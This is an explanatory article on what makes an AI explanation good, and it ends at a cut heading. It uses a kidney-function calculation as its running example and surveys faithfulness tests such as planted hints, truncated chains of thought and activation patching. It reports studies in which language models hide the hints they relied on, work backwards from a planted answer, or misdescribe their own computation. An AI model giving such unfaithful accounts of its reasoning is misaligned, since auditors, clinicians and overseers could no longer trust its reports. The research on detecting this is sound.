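# What makes an explanation good for a new reader: faithfulness, correctness and leading the reader to the intended conclusion

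## Three questions to ask of an explanation

In artificial intelligence (AI), an explanation is a text, a highlighting of the input or a description of a system's internals that someone offers as the reason for an answer or a behaviour. People have wanted such explanations for about as long as systems have made decisions about people. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025), MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a significant explanation component. The paper finds that the field still has no settled account of what a good explanation is, despite decades of new techniques.

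An explanation can be judged by three questions. Does it reflect how the system reached its answer (faithfulness)? Are its statements about the problem true (correctness)? Does it lead someone who has not seen it before to the conclusion its author intended (generalisation to new readers)? An explanation can meet one of these standards but not another.

### The forms explanations take

Much of the recent dispute concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models often write out intermediate steps before the final answer. This text is called the chain of thought, and people often present it as the model's reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) grant that writing the steps often improves performance, but argue that the text can mislead anyone who takes it as an explanation.

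Users of commercial products may never see the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide for developers, says that users of models like o3 and o4-mini see only a summary of it, for safety reasons. The summary may misrepresent the chain of thought, which may itself misrepresent what produced the answer.

A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, and may come from the model on request or from a separate program. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe programs that learn to explain from examples written by people. Such explanations tend to sound like a person's reasons, but nothing in the training guarantees a link to the model's decision.

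Other explanations contain no sentences. Some techniques mark the words of a text or the regions of an image that most influenced the output. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US Food and Drug Administration, applied two of these techniques to the same program, which looks for lesions in synthetic mammograms. The highlights from one technique were much closer to the lesions than those from the other. Researchers can also describe the computations inside a model, which is called mechanistic interpretability. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that few people without advanced expertise can use the results. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis, gives the extreme example of a list of every function that a network applied to an input, which would be of no use to a human.

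### What the terms mean

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what made the system give its answer. It comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will differ somewhere from the process it describes.

An explanation is correct if its statements about its subject matter are true and its steps are valid. Bad steps can still lead to a right answer, so a right answer doesn't show that the explanation is correct.

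An explanation generalises to new readers if it leads people or models that did not produce it to the conclusion its author intended. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) framed the standard this way for an experiment with models.

A fourth term, plausibility, appears throughout the literature and means how convincing an explanation seems to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as independent of whether the model was right or the explanation faithful, and treats the pursuit of it in AI as an ethical issue. Plausibility also varies with who is judging. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a lay reader may be persuaded by a medical explanation full of technical terms where a doctor sees flawed reasoning. Plausibility is easily confused with generalisation, which concerns what the reader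 goes on to conclude, but a reader can find an explanation convincing and still be unable to do anything with it.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Faithfulness is also called fidelity, descriptive accuracy or transparency, and plausibility is also called persuasiveness. Lago and colleagues use "plausibility" to mean agreement with an expert's ground truth, such as the true location of a lesion, which is much closer to correctness. Two studies that report plausibility scores may therefore have measured different things.

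### One patient, four explanations

Doctors sometimes need to know how well a patient's kidneys work before they choose a dose. The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates this from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove:

creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

Age is in years, weight in kilograms, creatinine in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and the result in millilitres per minute (mL/min). For women, the result is multiplied by 0.85. For a man of 60 who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, the formula gives (80 × 72) / (72 × 1.0) = 80 mL/min. His weight cancels the 72 in the denominator, so each year of error in his age changes the result by 1 mL/min.

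"The right answer" here means the value that the formula gives for these inputs, not a measurement of the man's kidney function. *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care* (Dworakowska, Małyszko and Bujalska-Zadrożny, 2026) reports that guidance no longer recommends the equation for routine estimates of kidney function, but that it is still used because drug labels rely on it. For one 63-year-old woman with obesity, the paper reports a result of either 55 or 77 mL/min, depending on which body weight is used, and the label of one of her drugs sets a lower maximum dose at 60 mL/min and below. The example gives only one weight for the man, so this choice does not arise.

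Calculations of this kind are a standard test for language models. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contains over a thousand of them, each with a patient note, a question, an answer and a worked explanation. For laboratory formulas, an answer passes if it is within 5% of the reference value, so for this man anything from 76 to 84 would pass and 75 would fail. Models went wrong by using the wrong equation, making arithmetic errors, or taking the wrong values from the note. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.73% accuracy when ordinary computer code handles the formula and the arithmetic. Most of the remaining errors still came from misreading the notes or from the benchmark's rules about the form of the answer.

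An explanation can contain a false step and still give the right answer. *MedCalc-R1* (2026) prints a model's explanation of a calculation for a 59-year-old woman who weighs 44 kg and has a creatinine of 4.2 mg/dL. The model's answer, 10 mL/min, matches the formula. But the model gives her body mass index as 18.7, when her weight divided by the square of her height (44.0 / 1.542²) is 18.5. The error doesn't change the answer, because the index serves only to classify her weight as normal and both figures are in the normal range. A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the model relied on any of these steps.

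Now let the explanation for the man of 60 vary.

Suppose the question includes a remark that a colleague got 80. The model copies the 80, then writes out the formula, the inputs and the division without a mistake. A pharmacist who checks the steps finds nothing wrong, and a student who follows them gets 80. But the explanation is unfaithful, because the model's answer came entirely from the remark. The example is less artificial than it may look. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2025) planted hints in questions across more than 9,000 test cases and reports that models systematically underreported them. If a model did the calculation and a hint only nudged it, omitting the hint might make the explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful, a distinction that Zaman and Srivastava press in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*

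Or suppose the model misreads the man's age as 65. It calculates (75 × 72) / (72 × 1.0) = 75 and writes out exactly that calculation. The explanation is faithful and the arithmetic is valid, but the age is wrong. A reader who has the patient note can correct the age to 60 and get the right answer, while a reader without it will probably accept 75.

A third explanation is both true and faithful: the model applied Cockcroft-Gault to the age, weight and creatinine in the note, with creatinine in mg/dL. The reader is the patient, whose lab report gives creatinine as 88 micromoles per litre (µmol/L). He does not know that this equals 1.0 mg/dL, so he enters 88 and gets 0.9 mL/min, which would mean his kidneys had almost stopped working. The writer could give him the version of the formula for µmol/L, which has 0.814 instead of 72 in the denominator (*Glomerular Filtration Rate Assessment in Children*),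 or convert the value for him. A worked explanation in *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) takes six steps to convert 85 µmol/L to 0.962 mg/dL.

Finally, a clear account might define each term, convert the units, show where the 72s cancel and mention in passing that the man is 65. Readers could all work through it and arrive at 75 without going back to the note. Their agreement wouldn't show how the model got there. The model may have misread the age, or it may have copied 75 from somewhere and worked backwards to produce the steps.

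| Explanation | Answer | Faithful? | Correct? | Leads new readers to the author's conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True steps, but the model copied a hint | 80 | No | Yes | Yes, to 80 |
| Faithful account of a misread age | 75 | Yes | No, the age is false | Only those who do not check the note |
| True and faithful account, unfamiliar units | 80 | Yes | Yes | Not this reader; a pharmacist would reach 80 |
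| Clear account with the wrong age | 75 | Unknown | No, the age is false | Yes, to 75 |

Someone who grades only the final answer will pass the explanation with the copied hint and fail the one with the misread age, even though only the second would help an engineer find a fault.

### Explaining the patient and explaining the model

Much of the disagreement over these standards comes from confusing two questions. "Why is this man's clearance 80?" is a question about the world, which can be answered from the patient note and the formula. "Why did the model answer 80?" is a question about a piece of software, and answering it takes evidence about the model that the note can't provide. Martens and colleagues make the same distinction between why a system denied someone a loan and why that person is not creditworthy. They add that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have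 trouble telling the two questions apart.

Confusing faithfulness with correctness is almost unavoidable in a chain of thought, because the same sentence can be read as a claim about the problem or about the model. For example, "The patient is 65" is false as a statement about the man, but it is true as shorthand for "the model took the patient to be 65", and it is the most useful sentence in the explanation. One could fairly call faithfulness a kind of correctness about the model, but it is worth reserving "correctness" for claims about the problem because the two require such different evidence. Proof that the model copied its 80 does not reveal an error in the derivation, and verifying every line of the derivation does not show that the model used it.

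Dworakowska and colleagues note that the age terms in creatinine-based equations largely stand in for changes in how much creatinine the body produces, and do not directly model a decline in filtration. A student who studies the formula might conclude from it that kidneys lose a fixed amount of function every year. The student has learned how an equation behaves, which helps more with getting the right number than with understanding kidneys. AI systems often use stand-ins too. When one does, a faithful explanation will name the stand-in, and a reader hoping for the underlying cause will be disappointed.

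An explanation generalises to new readers when they reach the conclusion its author intended, whether that conclusion is about the patient ("his clearance is 80") or about the model ("it read the age from the wrong line").

Which standard people demand depends largely on what they have to do next. An auditor or regulator examining a lender needs faithfulness, because they want to know what the system actually used. The explanation must not be selective either. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a rejected applicant which income and job tenure would have secured the loan, but withholds the fact that being male would have done so too. A student learning to calculate clearance has little reason to care how the model worked, and needs correct steps that they can follow. A doctor may want both faithfulness and correctness, since Lago and colleagues expect clinicians to compare the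 reasoning behind an output with their own judgement. The rejected applicant's demand is perhaps the hardest to meet, because to contest the decision they need an explanation that is true of the system and that they can understand. A chart showing how much each of a hundred inputs contributed to the outcome may be accurate and still not help them, whereas "another $200 of income would have changed the decision" gives them something to act on.

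## The case for faithfulness, and how it is tested

Auditors and engineers read an explanation as evidence about the system that gave it. An explanation that hides the real cause is worse for them than none, because it gives them a reason to stop looking. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, which they suggest may be the worst case, the judge may base the decision on reasons that had no part in the prediction.

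An unfaithful explanation can also mislead engineers. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the chain of thought describes a clear road. Engineers who trust the text will look for the wrong fault. Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people act, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

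Reading an explanation closely doesn't reveal whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing it with a person's explanation doesn't help either, because the model may have worked differently, and its mistakes need explaining too. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject judging faithfulness by whether users make better decisions. Suppose a tool highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users will trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. So a test of faithfulness has to change something (the input, the explanation or the model's internals) and record what the model then does.

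Barez and colleagues argue that researchers who work with language models often skip this step. They collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and judged that 21.7% relied on the text as a true account of the model's reasoning, including 14 of the 35 medical papers. The share is rough, since GPT-4o, a language model, sorted the papers from excerpts, and Barez and colleagues had counted 244 such papers rather than 217 in a July 2025 version of their paper.

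They set four requirements for a faithful chain of thought and illustrate them with a right triangle that has sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and so a perimeter of 30 cm. Each step must be causally relevant, so a step fails if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning. If the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model copies it and concludes 32, the steps about the hypotenuse did not produce the answer. The text must also be complete, disclosing every critical cause, and sound, following good standards of reasoning. They call the four jointly necessary but also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason badly. It is better not to require soundness strictly, since the explanation with the misread age was faithful despite its false step.

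### Erasing the input

Researchers first designed erasure tests for systems that cite part of a text as the reason for an answer. If the model relied on the cited words, deleting them should make it less confident, and keeping only those words should leave its confidence about the same. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, turned this into two scores. Write s(x) for the probability that the model gives to its original answer on the input x:

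comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the cited words)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the cited words)

Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative with 90% confidence, and the explanation cites the words "dull" and "lifeless". Without those words, the model's confidence drops to 30%. With only those words, it is 85%. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both scores are good, because higher is better for comprehensiveness and lower is better for sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" can be confusing, since a low score means that the words do suffice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) flips the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, so anyone comparing scores from different papers has to check which convention each one uses.

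DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of ranking words by importance. One used attention, the weights that a network gives to different words as it processes them. Another used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word. The last, LIME, alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. They deleted or kept the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, averaged the scores, and included a random ranking for comparison. They also measured how well each ranking matched the words that people had marked as evidence. These are the results for film reviews:

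| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Match with people's choices (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

Attention picked the words that people would have picked, but deleting the words LIME picked changed the model's confidence more. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, attention barely beat the random ranking on comprehensiveness (0.037 against 0.034) and tied with it on sufficiency. These results clearly show the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. The test does favor LIME, though, because LIME finds its words by altering the input and the test scores them the same way.

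Erasure tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. If a review calls the film "dreadful" twice, deleting one "dreadful" may change nothing even though the model relied on it. Herrewijnen and colleagues add a difficulty that matters more for language models. These models may use their extensive background knowledge to predict a sentiment even after every word expressing one has been deleted. They may also refuse to answer when the text looks too strange. Confidence can therefore drop because the input is strange, or stay the same because of the model's background knowledge.

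Researchers still use the method on language models, with some precautions. *SAE-Audit* (2026) had two language models read 250 clinical trial protocols and predict, among other things, whether each trial would be completed, quoting up to five passages as evidence. The researchers deleted the quoted passages, or kept only those, to measure how much each prediction depended on them, and did the same with random passages of the same number and length as a baseline. A simpler predictor, built on features from inside a network, explained its trial-completion predictions more faithfully than either language model explained its own, but it had an advantage because its explanation lists the largest terms in its own formula. Of the language models' quotations, 16–19% could not be found in the protocols. In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), models named their top three factors from a fixed list,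 and the researchers varied the factors to see which ones controlled the output. The three factors a model named were not reliably the three that most affected its output.

A chain of thought poses another problem because it may not cite particular words to keep or delete. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) extend sufficiency to free text by considering other inputs that could have had the same explanation. If the explanation contains what determined the answer, the model should give the same answer to all of those inputs.

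Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which other inputs are considered. Suppose that a model explains its estimate of 80 mL/min by saying that the man is 60 and his creatinine is 1.0 mg/dL. These two facts determine the estimate if every other patient under consideration also weighs 72 kg, but not if weights vary, since a 90 kg man with the same age and creatinine would get (80 × 90) / (72 × 1.0) = 100 mL/min. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that unless the model's output is constant given the explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another.

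They solve this by taking the inputs from the model's own beliefs. The model answers a question and explains its answer. Prompted with that explanation, it then writes alternative inputs that would fit it and answers each one. The score compares the new answers with the original. This should be a lenient test, because the model fills in whatever its explanation left out. A model that always assumed a man of 72 kg, for example, would pass. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient, and that larger or more accurate models did little better.

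### Planting a hint

The best-known tests for language models put a suspected cause into the prompt and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose whatever option was in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations argued for the wrong answers on other grounds, sometimes in detail, and never mentioned the position of the answers.

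*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the idea to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. The study used six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so greater length is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

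Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the design with 12 models with public weights and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then once with each of six hints. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong option. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, and another told the model that it had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. The others put the answer in a tag that looked like part of the dataset, described what an automatic grader expected, claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, or moved the wrong option to position A. A hint counted as influential only if the model changed its answer to the hinted one. Young checked only those cases to see whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

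The five hints given in words changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were not strongly related to model size. A second scoring method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

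| Hint | Disclosure, judge model | Disclosure, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag with the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is largest for the professor, probably because the phrase search passed any text that mentioned the professor's belief, whereas the judge model checked whether the reasoning depended on it. A chain of thought can mention the belief and then present its conclusion as independent of it.

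DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged its hints 74.8% of the time in Young's study, against 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. The July 2025 version of Barez and colleagues' paper cites a third study that found 59%. Each rate depends on the hints and the scoring rule as well as the model, so it would be a mistake to quote any of them as the faithfulness of DeepSeek-R1. The kind of hint can change the rate greatly. In a test on logic puzzles that Young cites, the same model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

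A change of answer is also imperfect evidence that the hint worked. With four options, a model whose answers vary between runs will sometimes pick the hinted one by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions, and only ones that the model answers correctly without the hint. The rate also covers only cases where a hint worked, so it doesn't show how often hints work. In Young's study, hints swayed one model 20.2% of the time and another 44.6%, a difference that would matter to someone deciding which to deploy.

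Someone who reads only a model's final answer will often miss its acknowledgement that it used a hint. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its final answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the chain of thought contained the relevant keywords in 93.0% of cases, but the final answers never did. Young describes this as suppression, which may be too strong, because the prompt told the models to select one option and a short reply has little room for reasons.

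*Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related test in which researchers insert a random word into the input and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions that word. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole input every time, which would tell the reader nothing about which words mattered. The paper instead records whether each insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned the word, then calculates the correlation between the two. Mentioning every word then does not raise the score. Across 62 models, the larger ones scored higher. Differences between models trained to follow instructions and models that imitated human explanations were often due to explanation length, since longer explanations mention more of the inserted words, whether or not those words changed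 the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) makes a similar comparison with whole concepts instead of single words, checking whether the concepts that most affect the answer are also the ones the explanation mentions.

Barez and colleagues agree with Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount is still a dangerous risk. That seems right for an auditor, who needs to know whether such omissions happen before relying on the text.

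### Cutting and corrupting the chain of thought

Unlike hint tests, which change the question, the tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) changed the reasoning. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They had a model reason through multiple-choice questions from eight sets. They then cut each chain of thought short after the first sentence, after the second, and so on, and each time asked the model for an answer based on what was left. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after six, the answer was probably settled before the last five were written.

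The results varied widely between tasks. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model probably didn't need it for the science questions. On the easiest set it scored 96% with or without a chain of thought, whereas on AQuA the chain of thought raised its score from 28% to 43%. But how often the chain of thought changed answers didn't always match how much it helped. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, it improved accuracy by only one point, yet it changed answers more often than on any set except AQuA.

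In a second test, Lanham and colleagues put a mistake into one sentence of a model's reasoning and let the model write the rest. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the share of the population owning at least four is 0.3 × 24% = 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options. Its answer changed from 7.2% to 4.67%, so it was evidently using the text. The ranking of tasks was nearly the same as in the first test.

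Two more tests examined other ways the text might help without stating the real reasoning. Replacing the chain of thought with rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy, so the extra room for computation did not explain the benefit. Rewording the chain of thought kept most of the benefit, which is evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing. The result for dots doesn't hold for every model. In their July 2025 version, Barez and colleagues cite later work in which suitably trained models solved more problems when given meaningless filler.

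Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. *LIFT* (2025) restates the cutting test in terms of probability. For a question q, an answer a and reasoning steps r₁ to rₙ, the score for step i is

log p(a | q, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

The score is how much the log-probability of the answer falls when step i and all later steps are removed. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the model may still give the same answer, but the score is log(0.9 / 0.6) ≈ 0.41 (with natural logarithms), which shows that the removed steps made the answer more likely.

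Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. Siegel and colleagues, who tested faithfulness by inserting words, found the opposite. This is one of several conflicts between tests that are all said to measure faithfulness. A large model can often answer without its written reasoning, so cutting that reasoning changes little. But a lack of change doesn't prove that the model ignored the reasoning. The July 2025 version of Barez and colleagues' paper describes evidence that networks can reach the same result by several routes at once, so when researchers block one, another takes over.

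### Intervening on the model's internals

All the tests so far use only the model's inputs and outputs, which don't reveal every cause of its answers. Barez and colleagues argue that when a model reaches its answer by an internal shortcut but writes a coherent derivation, only examining its internals will show that the derivation isn't how it got there.

Activations are the numbers that a network computes as it processes an input. In activation patching, researchers record some of them during one run, insert them into another and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the note about the man with the kidney test gives his age as 60 in the first run and 65 in the second. If inserting certain activations from the second run into the first changes the answer from 80 to 75, those activations carry his age to the result. To test a chain of thought this way, researchers would find the activations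 that correspond to a written step, then swap or remove them. If the answer didn't change, that would suggest that the network didn't use the step to reach it.

A related method, the attribution graph, traces which internal features contributed to an output. Barez and colleagues report two findings that Lindsey and colleagues made with it. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using some features that calculate and others that act like a lookup table, for instance for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. But when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, as children learn to do at school. In the second, the model was given a trigonometry problem with a planted hint that the answer was 4. It wrote what looked like a forward derivation with an intermediate value of 0.8, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to produce the 0.8. A hint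 test would have revealed that the model didn't mention the hint, but not how it had built a false derivation around it.

In the July 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues warn that these methods take a lot of computation and may not scale well to larger models. They also warn that swapping activations, known as patching, can change more of the meaning than researchers intend. Patching can show that a step affected the answer without showing that the written description of the step is accurate.

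### Causing an answer and reporting its causes

That last limit applies well beyond patching. A text can cause an answer or report what caused it, and it can do either without the other.

In the triangle example with the false hint, the model copies "= 32 cm" into its final step and then concludes 32. Removing or altering that step would probably change the conclusion, so the text passes a cutting test. But it fails a hint test, because nothing in it shows that the 32 came from the prompt. Another model might answer "80" straight away and, when asked why, reply that it copied the colleague's figure. That reply came too late to influence the answer, but it could be accurate. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning can affect the answer and still be unfaithful, or come after the decision and still be faithful. They use their tests to rule out particular failures and do not treat a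 pass as proof of faithfulness.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether a model's account of its answer mentions the reasoning that influenced it. The researchers inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought, telling it to leave an expected name out of its answer and giving a reason. In one version, the model should avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. In another, the reason was hatred of humans. The paper reports that such sentences shape the model's output, but that the model doesn't disclose their influence when it later explains its answer.

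*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) treats tests of whether the model causally depends on its chain of thought as a separate line of work from tests of whether the text mentions a cue. Which test to use depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to catch bad behaviour by reading the chain of thought wants to know that the model needs the text, since a model that can act without it can also act without revealing anything in it. Someone investigating bias in a decision wants the causes reported, whether the report was written before or after the decision.

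### What a faithful explanation may leave out

One objection to requiring faithfulness is that every usable explanation leaves out nearly everything the model did, because a complete list of its multiplications would be useless to a reader. It may therefore seem arbitrary to call an explanation unfaithful for leaving out a hint.

Barez and colleagues answer that a chain of thought has to work as a simplified causal model of the computation. It must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combine, but it need not put every computation into words. On this account, it can leave out the multiplications but must mention the hint, because knowing about the hint helps a reader tell what would happen without it, and a list of multiplications does not.

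That answer is reasonable, but it depends on what counts as "important". Barez and colleagues classify hidden shortcuts such as the lookup features as a loss of detail rather than a falsehood, and consider such text still useful after validation. The omission doesn't matter to someone who only wants the sum of 36 and 59, but it does matter to an engineer who wants to know which sums the model will get wrong, because a lookup table and a carrying procedure fail on different numbers. A text that gives 95 without mentioning the lookup is incomplete. If the model's explanation describes carrying the digits, which the model didn't do, the explanation is false, and the need to simplify doesn't excuse it.

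Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should establish where explanations are faithful enough to use, instead of looking for explanations that are faithful everywhere. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some kinds of input but not others. Lanham and colleagues found a wide gap between algebra and school science, which suggests that such boundaries exist. To draw them, researchers have to decide which omissions would matter, as the bank's failure to mention the applicant's sex did.

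## The case for correctness

Someone who opens a textbook to learn how to calculate a drug dose doesn't ask whether the author worked out the method or copied it from an older book. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but the evidence for the ring doesn't depend on the daydream, and chemistry students lose nothing if they never hear of it. Philosophers of science separate the context of discovery (how someone came to an idea) from the context of justification (the grounds for accepting it), and a learner needs the grounds. The model that copied 80 from a colleague's remark and then wrote out a flawless Cockcroft-Gault calculation therefore gave the student everything they needed.

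The steps matter as well as the answer, because the learner will use them again. Suppose a student reads in an explanation that the 72 in the formula's denominator is the patient's weight, so weight always cancels. For the man of 60 who weighs 72 kg, the student gets 80, which is right. For a man who weighs 90 kg but is otherwise the same, the student gets 80 again, but the formula gives 100. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that validity matters especially when people use a model's reasoning for teaching or debugging, because a wrong step can do damage later even if the answer was right.

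Clinicians are often in the learner's position. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, imagine a system that recommends a new dose and explains it by listing each factor's contribution: age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08, kidney function +0.15. The list may describe the algorithm accurately, but practitioners want to know why the change makes clinical sense. The paper draws partly on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, so it is better evidence that this need exists than of how common it is. It also favours "contextual plausibility" over exhaustive technical detail where appropriate, which is riskier than requiring the explanation to be true, because a recommendation can make sense to a nurse for reasons that are false.

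A student who can't check a step has to trust the explainer, and a model that copies its answers doesn't deserve much trust. Such a student has good reason to care about faithfulness, but only as evidence that the steps are true. Once someone has checked the steps, it no longer matters to the student where they came from.

### Why philosophers require explanations to be true

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim treated an explanation as an argument whose conclusion describes what needs explaining and whose premises explain it. For instance, a rod got longer because it is copper, someone heated it, and copper expands when heated. They required that the conclusion follow logically from the premises, and that the premises include a general law needed for the derivation, have empirical content, and be true.

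Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the premises have strong support from the available evidence, rather than that they be true. They rejected this weaker condition because an explanation could then be correct for a time and stop being correct when new evidence arrived. For example, doctors blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and acid until research in the 1980s pointed to a bacterium. Under the weaker condition, their explanation was correct until that research, whereas under Hempel and Oppenheim's condition it was never correct, even though the doctors had reasons to believe it.

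Their conditions were too easy to meet. In a counterexample usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger, someone deduces the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The Cockcroft-Gault calculation has the same flaw if it's taken as an explanation of the man's kidney function. It estimates how well his kidneys filter from the creatinine in his blood, but poor filtering makes creatinine build up, not the other way around. The calculation explains why the estimate is 80, but not why his kidneys work as they do.

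In *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), Wesley Salmon held that to explain an event is to show how it fits into the network of causal processes and interactions that produced it. He dropped the requirement that an explanation be a deductive argument but kept the requirement that it be true, since a cause that never operated produced nothing. Michael Strevens also requires truth in *Depth* (2008), although his procedure discards many true details. It starts from a true causal model that entails the event and removes every detail the entailment doesn't need. If a ball broke a window, the procedure removes the ball's colour and replaces its exact weight with "heavy enough". The factors that remain are the ones that made a difference.

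### Comparing an explanation with an expert's

The most direct test of correctness is whether an expert would give the same reasons. For images, researchers can measure this. Lago and colleagues divided the overlap between a highlight and the true lesion by the total area the two cover. They used synthetic mammograms so they would know exactly where each lesion was.

An expert has to read a written explanation to check whether it is correct. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, two clinicians graded models' explanations of electrocardiogram images. They judged 12 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37 explanations fully correct and 20 completely incorrect. Of GPT-4o's 40 explanations, they judged 2 fully correct and 23 completely incorrect. Newer models have since replaced both. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* saves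 experts' time by having them write out their reasoning once, which a judge model then uses to grade other models' reasoning. Across 12 models, the judge's verdicts matched those of experts with an average F1 score of 0.843, where 1 would be perfect. In one of its errors, the judge gave credit for a line of reasoning that the graded model had later rejected.

This kind of test is unfair to explanations that reach the answer by another valid route. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) grouped solutions to competition mathematics problems by technique and found that, on average, 24% of the models' correct solutions matched none of the human approaches collected. Experts can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, and found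 that 16 had an incorrect or unphysical official answer.

### Checking one step at a time

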